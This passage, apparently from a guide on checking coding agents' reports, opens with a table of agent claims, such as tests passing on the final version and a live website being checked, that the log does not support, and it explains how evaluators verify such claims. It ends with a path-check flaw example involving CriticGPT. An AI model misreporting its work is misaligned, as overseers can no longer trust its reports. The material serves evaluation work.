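| "The tests pass with the final version." | The last test run was at 14:02, and the last edit was at 14:10 | Unsupported |
| "I checked the live website." | The log has no such command | Unsupported |

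An evaluator that sees only a successful test result could easily misjudge the third claim. The evidence must therefore show when each command ran and which version of the files it used. For the fourth claim, the evaluator needs the complete log, because a shortened one can't show that the agent never visited the website.

Corrections also work differently here, because rewording isn't always enough. An evaluator can change "All 42 tests passed" to "41 tests passed and one did not run", but if the user needs to know whether the final version works, someone has to run the tests again to repair the third claim. The evaluator should also treat text inside files as material to check, since a comment such as "this function has passed review" isn't evidence that anyone reviewed it.

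A coding agent's report can be accurate even when its code is flawed. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a program must open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checks only that the file's path starts with those characters, so it would also accept a file in "/safedir2". An agent could truthfully report that it had added the check and that its tests passed. Finding the security flaw takes a critic like CriticGPT, which examines the code itself, so a team that relies on coding agents needs to check both the reports and the code.
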